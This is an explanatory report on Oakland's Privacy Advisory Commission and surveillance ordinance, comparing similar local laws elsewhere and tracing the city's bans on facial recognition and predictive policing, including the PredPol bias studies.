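# Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission as a model for local oversight of surveillance and algorithms

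## How Oakland's commission and surveillance ordinance work

The Privacy Advisory Commission is a nine-member volunteer body that advises the city council of Oakland, California, on surveillance technology and privacy. The city's surveillance ordinance, passed in May 2018, requires city departments, including the police, to present new surveillance technology to the commission in public and then get the council's approval before buying or using it. Other cities and counties have passed similar laws, and researchers and campaigners have asked whether the same procedure could govern algorithmic systems (software that classifies, predicts or recommends). Both the commission and the ordinance grew out of a dispute over one project, the Domain Awareness Center.

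### The Domain Awareness Center

The Domain Awareness Center was to be part of the city's Emergency Operations Center, where staff could watch live video, audio and data from many sources at once. City staff first raised the idea with a council committee in June 2009 because federal port security grants could pay for it, according to Joe DeVries's *Creation of a Privacy Advisory Commission* (2015), a city staff report. The first descriptions covered only the port and the airport, but by 2013 the plan covered the whole city. Staff told the council that year to expect a center running 24 hours a day, with law enforcement, the fire department, the port and emergency managers taking part, according to KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster. Brian Hofer's *How the Fight to Stop Oakland's Domain Awareness Center Laid the Groundwork* (2016) says the plan included more than 700 cameras across schools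 and public housing, facial recognition software, license plate readers (cameras that automatically read plates and store the time and place of each reading) and 300 terabytes of storage.

Hofer, a leading opponent of the center, joined a coalition against it called the Oakland Privacy Working Group some months after Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency. The group filled council meetings in a city where people remembered the FBI's surveillance of the Black Panthers. It also went through city emails. According to the East Bay Express, these showed that political protests were a major reason for building the system. Officials gave other reasons. Renee Domingo, then of the city's emergency management office, told the council that the center would connect systems that could not communicate, which would help with hill fires, a large earthquake, and everyday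 emergencies and crimes.

On March 4, 2014, the council approved a smaller version of the project. It authorized a contract of up to $1.6 million with Schneider Electric, limited the center to the port, and excluded 40 city traffic cameras, the gunshot detectors outside the port area, and the police and fire records systems. The resolution bars staff from adding facial recognition capabilities until the council expressly approves them, which is weaker than the prohibition Hofer describes. The council also told staff not to activate the center until an advisory body chosen by council members had written a privacy policy.

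That temporary committee met for more than a year, and the council adopted its policy in June 2015. Under the policy, staff could activate the center only in emergencies such as earthquakes, bomb threats or active shootings. Seven months later, Hofer told KQED that he didn't know of any time the city had used the center since then.

The DAC Ad Hoc Advisory Committee's recommendations outlasted the center. The committee concluded that Oakland had no process that fully informed the public and the council before city agencies acquired surveillance technology, and that local governments seeking federal grants sometimes failed to examine what the money would buy. It proposed a standing commission, a citywide ordinance and a right for injured people to sue. The council had also asked the committee for a policy on a thermal imaging camera for police aircraft, which it completed in two meetings.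 DeVries cited that speed as an argument for a permanent body.

The Oakland City Council created the commission in January 2016 and charged it with drafting the ordinance, which the council adopted on May 15, 2018. It is unclear whether the law covers the Port of Oakland, where the story began. In a staff report on the draft, the City of Oakland (2017) noted that the draft's definition of the city could be read to include the port, but that the City Charter gives the port's own board exclusive control of it. The current definition covers the city's departments, agencies, bureaus and subordinate divisions, and does not name the port.

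### Members, staff and powers

The mayor appoints the members, and each needs five council votes for confirmation. Council members may suggest names. In practice, the seats are divided mostly by district. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) for November lists one seat for each of seven districts, one at-large seat and one for the mayor. Two of the nine were vacant at the time.

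At least six members must live in Oakland, and none may hold elected office or have a financial interest in a company that sells surveillance equipment. The founding ordinance also calls for a range of backgrounds: a privacy lawyer or activist, a current or former law enforcement officer who has worked with surveillance equipment, an auditor or accountant, a computer security professional, and someone from an open-government group. Members are unpaid and may serve up to three consecutive three-year terms. Disputes over independence still arise. When the mayor nominated two people in July 2026, a commenter on the City of Oakland's *Appointments To Privacy Advisory Commission* page objected that both worked for the same company, one in a leadership role over the other.

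The commission has no guaranteed staff, and the City Administrator decides what help it gets. In 2015, DeVries estimated that existing employees could do the work in 10 to 15 hours a month, but warned that a surveillance ordinance might require more. He later became the city's chief privacy officer, and CityLab (2019) described him attending the monthly meetings.

The commission only advises on the most important decisions, which the City Council alone can approve. It cannot veto a purchase or order a department to stop using a technology. Its formal leverage is that staff must come to it first, in public, and the council must consider its recommendation before voting. When the ordinance passed, the ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* described it as requiring "review and approval by the Privacy Advisory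 Commission and City Council", but the commission's approval is not required.

### From proposal to council vote

The council amended the ordinance in January 2021, and the police still quote that version's reporting rules in their 2026 filings. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) defines surveillance technology as any software, device or system "used, designed, or primarily intended" to collect, keep, analyze, process or share information that someone could associate with an individual or group. Examples include license plate readers, gunshot detectors, body-worn cameras, social media analytics and cell site simulators, which imitate phone towers. The definition also covers software that forecasts crime, though a separate section now bans predictive policing and biometric surveillance such as facial recognition.

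Exemptions narrow the ordinance's scope considerably. It does not cover ordinary office equipment, handheld cameras, police interview-room cameras, dispatch and records management systems, or police departments' early warning systems. The council reasoned that traditional records systems pose no significant risk to civil liberties. An exempt device loses its exemption if the city adds a surveillance function to it.

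The process starts with notice to the commission's chair, which staff must give before they apply for a grant or solicit proposals for a technology that the council has not already approved. The chair then puts the matter on the next agenda. This requirement addresses the complaint about the Domain Awareness Center, where public debate came only after the grants.

Staff then write an impact report and a use policy. The impact report describes how the technology works, where the city might deploy it, what it costs, what data it gathers and how it could affect civil rights, including any bias "via algorithm". It must also describe the alternatives staff considered, why they rejected each one, and what experience other governments have had with the product. The use policy sets out who may use the technology and for what, how long the city keeps the data, who else may see them, what training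 users need, and how the city will detect and punish misuse. The policy is legally enforceable, so breaking it violates the ordinance.

The commission reviews both documents at a public meeting and recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff may take the proposal to the council without one, so the commission cannot block a proposal by failing to act.

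The commission ranks the technologies that the city already owned in 2018 by their potential effect on civil liberties, and staff work down the list, covering at least one a month. The city may keep using a technology in the meantime. But if the commission lets its 90-day deadline pass and the council then fails to approve the technology within four meetings, the city must stop using it until the council approves it.

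Before approving a surveillance technology, the council must consider the commission's recommendation and determine that the technology's benefits to the community outweigh its costs, that the proposal safeguards civil rights and civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. The ordinance provides no method for weighing an arrest against a loss of privacy, and it expressly leaves the question of alternatives to the council's judgment. A court asked to overturn an approval would probably find it easier to conclude that the council had skipped a step than that it had weighed the benefits and costs wrongly.

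Staff also need council approval before they use a technology for a new purpose or sign a data-sharing agreement with an outside body. But the approval rules do not stop anyone from giving the police evidence from surveillance technology for a criminal investigation, or stop the police from accepting it. A shopkeeper, for example, can hand over camera footage without this review.

### Annual reports, emergencies and lawsuits

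The city reviews each approval every year. For each technology, staff must file an annual report on how they used it, whom they shared data with, any complaints or violations, what it cost, and whether it achieved its purpose. The report must also give the race of each person subject to the technology, unless the commission finds in writing that this information would not be useful enough to justify the burden or intrusion of collecting it.

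The commission can then find that the benefits still outweigh the costs and that civil liberties remain safe, recommend that the city stop using the technology, or propose changes to the use policy. It sometimes proposes changes. Minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June 4 show that in April 2026, members backed the annual report on Crime Tracer, a police records search tool, but voted to strike a request to change vendors and to require any new vendor to comply with the existing policy. The council must also revisit its original cost-benefit finding. If it sets that finding aside, the city must stop using the technology.

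City staff may bypass prior approval in two situations. The first is "exigent circumstances," when a law enforcement agency believes in good faith that it needs the technology because of an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, or because evidence about such an emergency is about to be destroyed. The second is an event of at least 10,000 people that could draw national media attention and where staff have reason to expect such an emergency. In both cases, staff must stop using the technology when the emergency or event ends, discard data not needed for an ongoing investigation, and report the use to the commission at its next meeting. They must return borrowed equipment within seven days or when the emergency ends, whichever comes first, unless the council approves the technology or grants more time.

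The ordinance is enforced largely through a private right of action, which lets members of the public sue. Anyone may ask a court to order the city to comply. A person whom the city has surveilled in violation of the ordinance can also recover damages of at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. Plaintiffs who win also recover legal fees. City employees who break the rules face retraining, suspension or dismissal. The temporary committee had wanted to make misuse of the Domain Awareness Center a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail, but the ordinance contains no criminal penalty.

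### The police drone program

Drones entered the process through the emergency exception. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC Feb. 6th Agenda Packet* (2020) listed a police report on an exigent use of a drone, followed by the impact report and proposed use policy for a regular program. The commission voted unanimously on May 14, 2020 to recommend the policy. The City of Oakland's *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Privacy Policy* (2020) entry shows that it reached the council's calendar on December 1, more than six months later. The council approved it by resolution, and the program began in March 2022.

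The Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-25* (2021) limits drones to listed situations, such as serving high-risk warrants on armed or dangerous people. Any emergency deployment outside the list requires a report to the chief of police. Another version of the order allows only an incident commander of lieutenant rank or above to decide to launch a drone, except in an emergency.

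The police department's annual report for 2025, in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's June 2026 packet, lists 131 drone deployments, including one by the county sheriff's office. That was up from 126 in 2024 but well below 220 in 2023. Of the department's own deployments, 48 were for arrests of armed or dangerous people, 32 for warrants and 26 for barricaded suspects. Officers detained 341 people in connection with drone deployments, of whom 150 were Hispanic and 147 Black. Half of the Hispanic detainees were detained in connection with one incident, a fatal shooting at a warehouse party. The department's own drone unit reviewed the deployment logs, and the department recorded no policy violations.

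As evidence that the drones were effective, the police wrote that they had located 341 people and that officers had recovered 80 firearms at the scenes. The number of people located matches the total number detained in 2025 and in both previous years, which suggests that it counts people held at a scene rather than people a drone found. The department also argued that without drones officers would use entry teams, dogs or searches on foot, all with a higher risk of violence. Its figures on dogs give mixed support to this argument. Bites fell from two in 2024 to none in 2025, but dog deployments rose from 48 to 86.

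The report omits some of the information the ordinance requires. Under total annual cost, the police gave only a training estimate of about $426,000, with no figure for the aircraft and no source of funding. They summarized three public comments, two against drones and one in favor, but did not include the required analysis of whether the use policy adequately protects civil rights.

The commission considered the drone report on June 4, 2026, with five members present, the minimum for a quorum. Draft minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for July 2 show that members discussed license plate readers and the crime laboratory at that meeting, and asked the police to include evidence on one plate-reader change in the next annual report. The minutes list "None" under discussion of the drone report. Vice Chair Henry Gage III moved to forward the drone report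 to the council with a finding that the benefits outweighed the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights were safe, and all five members voted in favor.

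## What other cities and counties copied, and what they left out

Oakland set up its privacy commission early, but several places passed surveillance ordinances before Oakland did. Fidler (2020), in *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment*, compared 14 local laws and dated the earliest, Seattle's, to March 2013. The original law had no enforcement provisions, did not count software as surveillance technology, and let police use equipment temporarily without the council's approval. In 2016 it came out that Seattle police had acquired Geofeedia, software for monitoring social media, without giving the notice city law required. The council rewrote the law in July 2017.

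Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, passed its surveillance ordinance in June 2016, almost two years before Oakland passed one in May 2018. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet that the advocacy group Secure Justice wrote for Portland, Oregon, calls the county the first in the country to adopt the current model. Nashville followed in June 2017, Berkeley and Davis in March 2018, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, in December 2018. Oakland had already created its commission in January 2016, five months before Santa Clara County's ordinance.

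Bills to extend the procedure across California failed. One passed the state Senate in 2017 and died in the Assembly. *California County Oversight of Use Policies For Surveillance Technology* lists a later bill, SB 1186, in a series meant to take the local reforms statewide, and reports that it did not become law either. The laws have therefore spread one council at a time, and Fidler found that each took about two years to pass.

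### How many places have a law

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns for these ordinances under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), is the usual source for how many places have them. Its Wisconsin and Georgia affiliates both count 26 jurisdictions, and the Georgia affiliate says nearly 18 million people live in them. That population figure almost certainly includes New York City's more than eight million residents. New York's law requires the police to publish use policies and annual reports, but the city council has no power to reject a technology.

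Adoption was fastest in the early years. When Dayton and Detroit passed the 20th and 21st laws, Marlow, an ACLU lawyer on the campaign, calculated that one had passed every 2.67 months on average. Secure Justice counted 22 laws in January 2022, so the ACLU's count of 26 implies that only about four more have passed since then.

Adoption sped up again in the second half of 2026. Urbana, Illinois, began requiring council approval for new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. Pflugerville, Texas, passed a law covering artificial intelligence as well as surveillance tools. *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* (Leh, 2026) reported that the city had recently canceled its contract with Flock Safety, which sells license plate readers. Anchorage adopted reporting and oversight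 rules in November, according to *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance* (2026), and Atlanta passed an ordinance in December. The ACLU may not count all four, because a reporting requirement is much weaker than a council vote.

### The model bill and the people who promoted it

The ACLU published a model bill in 2016. The 2021 version (ACLU, 2021) covers agencies that seek funds for surveillance technology, including through grant applications, and agencies that acquire or borrow it, with or without payment. Those clauses matter because police often get equipment through federal grants, donations or loans, which may never appear in a city budget.

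Local advocates brought the text to other places. CityLab credited Oakland's commission, led by Brian Hofer, with helping pass surveillance legislation in the area. Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* describes its volunteer chapters working on laws in the Bay Area, greater Boston and New York, alongside the ACLU, Secure Justice and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

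Councils edited the model bill heavily. It bans nondisclosure agreements with vendors, which can keep defendants and the public from learning how a tool works. Fidler found an explicit ban in only four of the 14 laws, including Oakland's. Cambridge's first draft, in 2016, restricted these agreements, but later drafts did not, and the council's records contain no explanation for the change. In Santa Clara County, only the public defenders raised the subject.

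The model also calls for an analysis of whether a technology would harm some groups more than others. In April 2021, Rebecca Williams reviewed 16 local laws for the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post* and found that none had adopted that language in full and three did not mention discrimination.

Councils argued most about the right to sue. ACLU representatives in Santa Clara County repeatedly pressed for enforcement and conceded other provisions. In Cambridge, the first draft let residents sue, the next drafts did not, and a later one let them sue only after notifying the city and waiting 90 days. The final law dropped those conditions. Palo Alto expressly prohibited private lawsuits. This right matters because, as Fidler points out, courts have little power to enforce local surveillance rules on constitutional grounds if the ordinance gives nobody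 a right to sue.

### Six ordinances compared

The table compares Oakland with the five places already named whose laws are best documented. It relies mainly on Fidler's 2020 and Williams's 2021 readings of the ordinances, and it gives Seattle's exclusions as of 2026.

| Place and date of law | Who reviews before the vote | Who decides | Are police covered? | Can residents sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
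| Seattle, 2013, rewritten 2017 | City privacy office and a community working group | City Council | Yes, but not body-worn cameras or cameras on police vehicles | Limited right, for court orders only |
| Santa Clara County, June 2016 | No separate body | Board of Supervisors | Yes | Limited right |
| Berkeley, March 2018 | A citizens' commission | City Council | Yes, but not fixed security cameras on city property | Limited right, with damages capped at $15,000 |
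| Davis, March 2018 | Police commission, by custom | City Council | Yes | Limited right |
| Oakland, May 2018 | Privacy Advisory Commission | City Council | Yes, but not dispatch and records systems | Anyone, for a court order; people under unlawful surveillance, for damages |
| Cambridge, December 2018 | No separate body | City Council | Yes | Anyone injured by a violation |

A "limited right" to sue usually means that a resident must first give the government written notice and a period such as 90 days to fix the violation. An agency that breaks the rules can therefore avoid a lawsuit by correcting the violation after someone complains.

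None of the six exempts its police outright. But Williams found that only four of the 16 laws covered every department without exceptions for certain police technologies or investigations. Fourteen had exceptions for situations such as emergencies, software patches or large events. Four did not cover equipment acquired from the federal government, the kind of acquisition that started Oakland's dispute.

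### Few places copied the commission

Far more places adopted the ordinance than the standing commission. Williams found an independent review body in only four of the 16 places: Berkeley, Oakland, San Francisco and Seattle. Secure Justice adds Davis, where the existing police commission had joined the process even though the ordinance did not mention it. In all the other places except New York, the elected body both examined and voted on the proposal. Fidler suggests that cost is the likely reason, since a separate body needs staff and time.

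San Diego came closest to copying Oakland. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, according to a San Diego Union-Tribune history republished by the local advocacy group PANA in *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). Officials presented the lights as a way to save energy and study traffic. Police then used the data in 175 criminal investigations and during Black Lives Matter protests without warrants or court orders, according to Restore the Fourth. The city ended the project in 2020.

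That November the San Diego council gave initial approval to two ordinances, one regulating surveillance technology and one creating a Privacy Advisory Board. It did not give final approval until August 2022. The city first had to negotiate with its unions, and a council member asked for a study of the costs, which the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst produced as *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022). The law follows Oakland's procedure, with a board of community leaders and technology experts reviewing proposals before the council votes. But the council narrowed the ordinance by exempting local officers who serve on federal task forces. The Tenth Amendment Center (2022), a group that favors limits on federal power, criticized the exemption.

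In November 2026, Atlanta's city council considered a proposal for a similar body, a surveillance technology review panel, and monthly audits of the police, according to Focal News' *Atlanta City Council Weighs Surveillance Oversight Ordinance with ACLU-Backed Review Panel* (2026). Toone (2026) reported in *Atlanta City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance* that the law passed in December requires a public inventory of surveillance technology and oversight of its use.

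Secure Justice argues that an ordinance without a commission solves little, because council members and their staff do not become experts in surveillance technology or privacy law just by voting on them. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The group cites its own preliminary analysis of seven Bay Area jurisdictions and favorable statements from officials, including Oakland's chief privacy officer and a deputy police chief. The fact sheet also reports that the seven California governments had permanently rejected only one proposal and had never ordered an agency to stop using existing equipment. Reviewers usually amended the use policy, and the elected body then approved it. Davis's police chief, Darren Pytel, told the group, "So far council has approved most of what we've asked for."

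### Seattle's staff-run review

In Seattle, city employees do most of the work. Before acquiring any nonstandard technology, a department must submit an assessment to the city's Privacy Office, which decides whether the product counts as surveillance. In Oakland, the department that wants the technology makes that first decision.

Seattle's Privacy Office first checks whether a technology meets the definition in the city's ordinance. The ordinance covers technology meant mainly for watching or analyzing what identifiable people do, if its use could reasonably be expected to raise concerns about civil liberties, free speech, racial equity or social justice. Reviewers then check its exclusions, which cover traffic enforcement cameras, security cameras on city property, everyday office technology, tools that monitor only city employees, and data that people knowingly and voluntarily provide.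 They also consider warning signs, such as a disparate impact on disadvantaged groups or a high likelihood that outsiders will get personal data and use it for their own purposes.

If a product is surveillance technology and no exclusion applies, a Seattle department needs the council to approve a surveillance impact report. A community working group also reviews these reports. Williams found that Seattle was the only one of the 16 places to require an equity impact assessment, and that its published records were the most complete and the easiest to find. But some of the analysis was weak. Seattle staff had judged a technology's effect on equity solely by the absence of complaints. The process is also slow. Critics whom Fidler cites complained that reviews lasted six months or more before they reached the working group, and that the law still did not address data sharing between government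 agencies.

Every quarter, Seattle's chief technology officer must send the council a list of everything the office reviewed, with reasons, and post it online. Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) covers 104 technologies and projects. The office classified 90 as something other than surveillance, including Pocketalk, a translation app that uses AI. Of the remaining 14, only the fire department's drones, which would stream live video to commanders without recording it, needed a new impact report.

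The other 13 all belonged to the police. Two of them, an app for body-worn camera footage and a replacement camera in an evidence room, fell under exclusions. Staff decided that impact reports the council had already approved covered the remaining 11, and that none was a "material change," meaning a new capability or use. Seven of the 11 were computers, software or other equipment for extracting and analyzing data from phones and computers, all covered by one approved report on extraction tools.

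Staff in Seattle's Privacy Office can decide that a new tool is covered by an earlier council approval, so the council doesn't have to vote again whenever the police replace a laptop. This also gives staff a good deal of discretion. One item they reviewed was a hidden recorder that would replace the police department's existing body wires and add a camera. Staff approved the audio function under a report on wires and the video function under a separate report on camera systems, so the council did not vote on the combined device. They also judged that Passware, a program that decrypts data on phones and computers, was similar enough to extraction tools the council had already approved. Those decisions may well be right, and outsiders can check them because the reasons are published. In Oakland, though, a public meeting would be the natural place to argue about whether a replacement does something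 new, while in Seattle the Privacy Office can settle the question itself.

### Early compliance

The first assessments found more evidence of disclosure than of restraint on surveillance. *New CCOPS on the Beat* (DeGroff and Cahn, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, concluded that the laws appeared to be increasing transparency and local control, but that it was too early to know their full effect. Its main example outside Oakland was Cambridge, whose second annual report was 62 pages long and covered more than 40 technologies in 23 departments. The police alone reported 26. A council committee then asked for detailed figures on ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system, including how often residents had reported shots that it missed.

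Cambridge's surveillance filings were thorough, but they also included a motor vehicle registry website and TweetDeck, a program for managing Twitter accounts, and Williams questioned whether such things belonged in the process. Other places published far less. Fifteen of the 16 laws required annual reports, but Williams found reports for 2020 from only five places, and Palo Alto's contained almost no information. DeGroff and Cahn warned that some agencies submitted boilerplate, and that the disclosures would achieve little unless local groups kept reading and using them.

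Berkeley fell behind on its reviews, and two years after its ordinance passed, the council had properly reviewed only one policy, for body cameras. The law still proved useful when the city manager tried to acquire CycloMedia, which takes panoramic street images, without following the required procedure. The mayor and several council members objected and sent the purchase back through review. Davis worked faster, and in 2019 its council approved policies for body cameras, plate readers used in parking enforcement, and Cellebrite devices, which extract data from phones. Davis officers must now get a warrant before using Cellebrite.

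Some proposals never reached a vote. In Somerville, next to Cambridge, police withdrew requests for license plate readers and for BriefCam, a video analysis program, after council members pushed back, according to Restore the Fourth. The group also says that the prospect of an ordinance stopped a partnership between Cambridge police and Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. Restore the Fourth campaigns for these laws, so it has reason to credit them, but a count of formal rejections would miss withdrawals like these. It also describes a failure in San Francisco, where police used private businesses' cameras to watch protests without the approval that the city's ordinance required for police cameras.

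### San Diego's license plate readers

San Diego's ordinance faced a harder test in 2026, over Flock's license plate readers. The council had approved the Flock contract in 2023 and several times since, most recently in June 2026, but on November 16 it voted 7–0 to end the contract. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reprint of a story by the public broadcaster KPBS, describes how the votes shifted.

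San Diego Councilman Stephen Whitburn had repeatedly supported the city's Flock license plate readers, but he turned against them in October because residents feared that federal immigration agents were using them. The local ACLU foundation had sued the city and its police department in September. On October 21, a council committee voted to end the Flock contract, though the full council still had to approve the decision and Mayor Todd Gloria could veto it (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). Gloria said that month that limiting plate readers would make life easier for criminals.

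On November 12, news broke that San Diego police had allegedly used the system in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. Councilman Raul Campillo withdrew his support, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto. The next day the mayor said he would not issue one.

San Diego's ordinance requires a yearly review at which council members can change or cancel their approval of each technology, and the council president moved that review from December to November. But the council had kept the cameras running under the same procedure for three years, and the members who switched cited immigration enforcement and the alleged police misuse. An annual vote makes it easier for a council to reverse itself once opinion has changed, though there is little evidence from San Diego that the review changes opinion on its own.

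Gloria promised to switch the cameras off within 24 hours, and the city is due to remove them by February 1, 2027 (Ludy, 2026, *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras*). The council's decision also covered the city's smart streetlights (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*).

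## Facial recognition, predictive policing and the wider question of algorithms

San Diego's council canceled its license plate readers after three years of use. Oakland has gone further by banning some types of algorithmic systems entirely, regardless of the product. It banned facial recognition in 2019. In January 2021 it extended the ban to other biometric surveillance and to predictive policing, which is software that uses past records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. The city had nearly bought a predictive policing product six years earlier.

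### The PredPol decision

In the fall of 2014 Tim Birch, the Oakland Police Department's head of research and planning, learned about PredPol at a national conference for police chiefs. PredPol grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, into whether scientists could predict crimes the way they predict earthquake aftershocks. The software used the time, place and type of past crime reports to mark 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map where it calculated that crime was most likely during an officer's shift. Birch thought it could help a short-staffed department. In January 2015 he persuaded Mayor Libby Schaaf to earmark $150,000 for it over two years.

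Paul Figueroa, then assistant chief, worried that the software would put certain neighborhoods under disproportionate scrutiny and erode trust in the police. Birch told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that he came to agree in April 2015, withdrew his funding request and told the mayor that the department would not use PredPol. He said the software might reduce crime but could also lead to even more disproportionate stops of Black and Hispanic people. The public did not learn of his decision until December 28, 2016.

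In June 2015, two months after Birch says he withdrew the request, the Oakland Privacy Working Group objected in an open letter to the council that the mayor's proposed budget still contained $150,000 for predictive policing software that the council had never debated. The letter also appears among the public comments on City of Oakland's *Adoption Of The FY 2015-2017 Biennial Budget*. In November 2016 the student-run news service Oakland North reported in *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* that the 2016–17 budget allocated $75,000 for such software, half the original sum. According to the article, Brian Hofer, by then the commission's chair, said the purchase was at a standstill but that this could change within a year.

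Both accounts can be true if Birch withdrew the department's request and the money stayed in the budget, since an allocation doesn't require a purchase. But Birch's recollection is the only evidence for the April date, and his decision may have been less final than he later said.

The commission cannot have caused the April 2015 decision because it did not exist yet. It first met in July 2016, according to the City of Oakland. The activists' letter also came too late. Public pressure may have mattered indirectly, because the fight over the Domain Awareness Center had ended only a year earlier and Birch's main concern was that residents would see the software as racial profiling. The letter and the new commission may also have discouraged officials from spending the money later, though there is no sign that anyone tried. Oakland Privacy's *PredPol Software Purchase Canceled* (2017) announced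 the cancellation alongside the commission's vote for the draft surveillance ordinance, which makes the two events look more connected than they were.

Other Bay Area departments dropped PredPol for more ordinary reasons. Richmond found no measurable effect on crime. Milpitas decided the benefit was too small for the cost, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

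### Simulating PredPol on Oakland's records

Oakland's police never used PredPol, but an influential study of the software was based on their records. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) asked what would have happened if the department had used it to look for drug crime. Both worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that studies human rights violations.

Researchers ran police reports of drug crimes in Oakland from 2010 and 2011 through an algorithm published by PredPol's developers. They also combined a 2011 national health survey with census data to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. The police records showed 200 times more drug arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than in other neighborhoods, Oakland North reported, while the survey suggested that drug use was spread across the city. The algorithm would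 have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighborhoods. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races.

HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) explains how bias in predictive policing could get worse over time. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so the algorithm predicts the most crime in those places and police send more officers there. The officers find further offenses, which go back into the data, and the next forecast predicts even more crime in the same places. This feedback loop can start even if the original records are accurate, because the extra patrols make later records unrepresentative.

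PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the company used reports of crimes such as break-ins, robberies and assaults, which he considered more objective, and did not use drug arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the researchers answered that their data included reports that had not led to an arrest. They had chosen drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it, and they argued that any records overrepresenting some places would cause the same problem. They also defended their assumption that people commit drug crimes where they live, noting that about 65 percent of the incidents involved possession.

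Their answer on arrests is convincing, but the choice of drug crime matters more than they acknowledge. Police find much drug crime by looking for it, whereas burglary victims usually call the police, so extra patrols should add fewer burglaries to the records. The simulation shows that a feedback loop can occur, but not how strong it would be for the crimes PredPol was meant to forecast.

### What PredPol actually predicted

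Lum and Isaac's study did not involve actual predictions, as The Markup (2021), a nonprofit newsroom, noted in a later investigation with Gizmodo that did. The reporters found 7.4 million predictions on an unsecured server linked from the Los Angeles police website. They removed trial runs and agencies with less than six months of data, which left 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies over nearly three years.

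The Markup found that neighborhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents received more predictions. Many whiter and wealthier areas went years without one. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for a low-income housing complex, but only 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away. Records of more than 270,000 arrests in 11 cities showed that places with many predictions already tended to have high arrest rates.

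MacDonald said that the software reflected crimes reported by victims and directed police to the neighborhoods most at risk. The disparity alone does not prove him wrong, since crime may have been higher there. But federal surveys have found that white victims of violent crime are less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims, and that higher-income people report crimes less often than low-income people. The forecasts can therefore be skewed even if patrols don't influence the data.

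The findings also weaken the company's reply to Lum and Isaac. In KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* (2020), MacDonald said that PredPol never used arrest data or made predictions for crimes that left room for officer bias, such as drug offenses. The Markup found four places using it to predict drug crimes. MacDonald then said that the company advised against this but left the choice to its clients. The Markup could not establish how the predictions affected policing, because only one agency supplied more than a few days of data on when officers visited the marked areas.

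PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021 and planned to shut down at the end of 2023, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023). SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers. Momi writes in a law journal post that SoundThinking has since built Geolitica's software into its own products. SoundThinking also sells Crime Tracer, the records search tool that Oakland police used until June 2026. Oakland's ban applies to forecasting, so the city can still buy SoundThinking's other products.

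### Oakland's bans

Hofer brought a proposal to ban facial recognition to the commission in May 2019, and the council adopted a ban that year. San Francisco had already passed one. In the summer of 2020 the commission took up predictive policing and a broader biometric ban. Minutes in the commission's *PAC Aug 6 Meeting Packet* show that it discussed at length which technologies the biometric ban should cover. By September the draft referred to "remote" biometric surveillance, and the final version allows the police crime laboratory to analyze DNA.

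The Oakland City Council approved the changes unanimously, and they took effect on January 12, 2021. The table summarizes the definitions the council adopted.

| Banned technology | What the ban covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Automated or partly automated tools that help identify people by their faces, or use the face, head or body to infer emotions, associations or location | Face unlock on standard phones used for city business |
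| Other remote biometric recognition | Tools that identify people, or produce information about them, from traits observed at a distance; voice recognition | Finger and palm prints taken by hand during an investigation or detention |
| Predictive policing | Algorithms that use existing data to forecast high-risk places or times, or people and groups likely to be connected to a crime | Software that only maps or charts past crime, such as heat maps |

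City staff may not obtain, request or use these technologies or any information from them, so police cannot ask another agency to run a face search for them. The ban applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the surveillance ordinance, so the exception for emergencies does not appear to override it. Staff who receive banned information without asking for it must report the incident to the commission. They must also destroy the information, unless the law requires them to keep it as evidence that could clear a suspect.

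The feedback loop was a central argument for banning predictive policing. In a December 2020 letter to the council, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and 16 other groups said forecasts would keep sending police back to communities they already overpoliced. But the exemption for heat maps leaves part of this problem in place. Even without a forecast, if commanders send patrols wherever a map shows the most past crime, officers will record more crime there.

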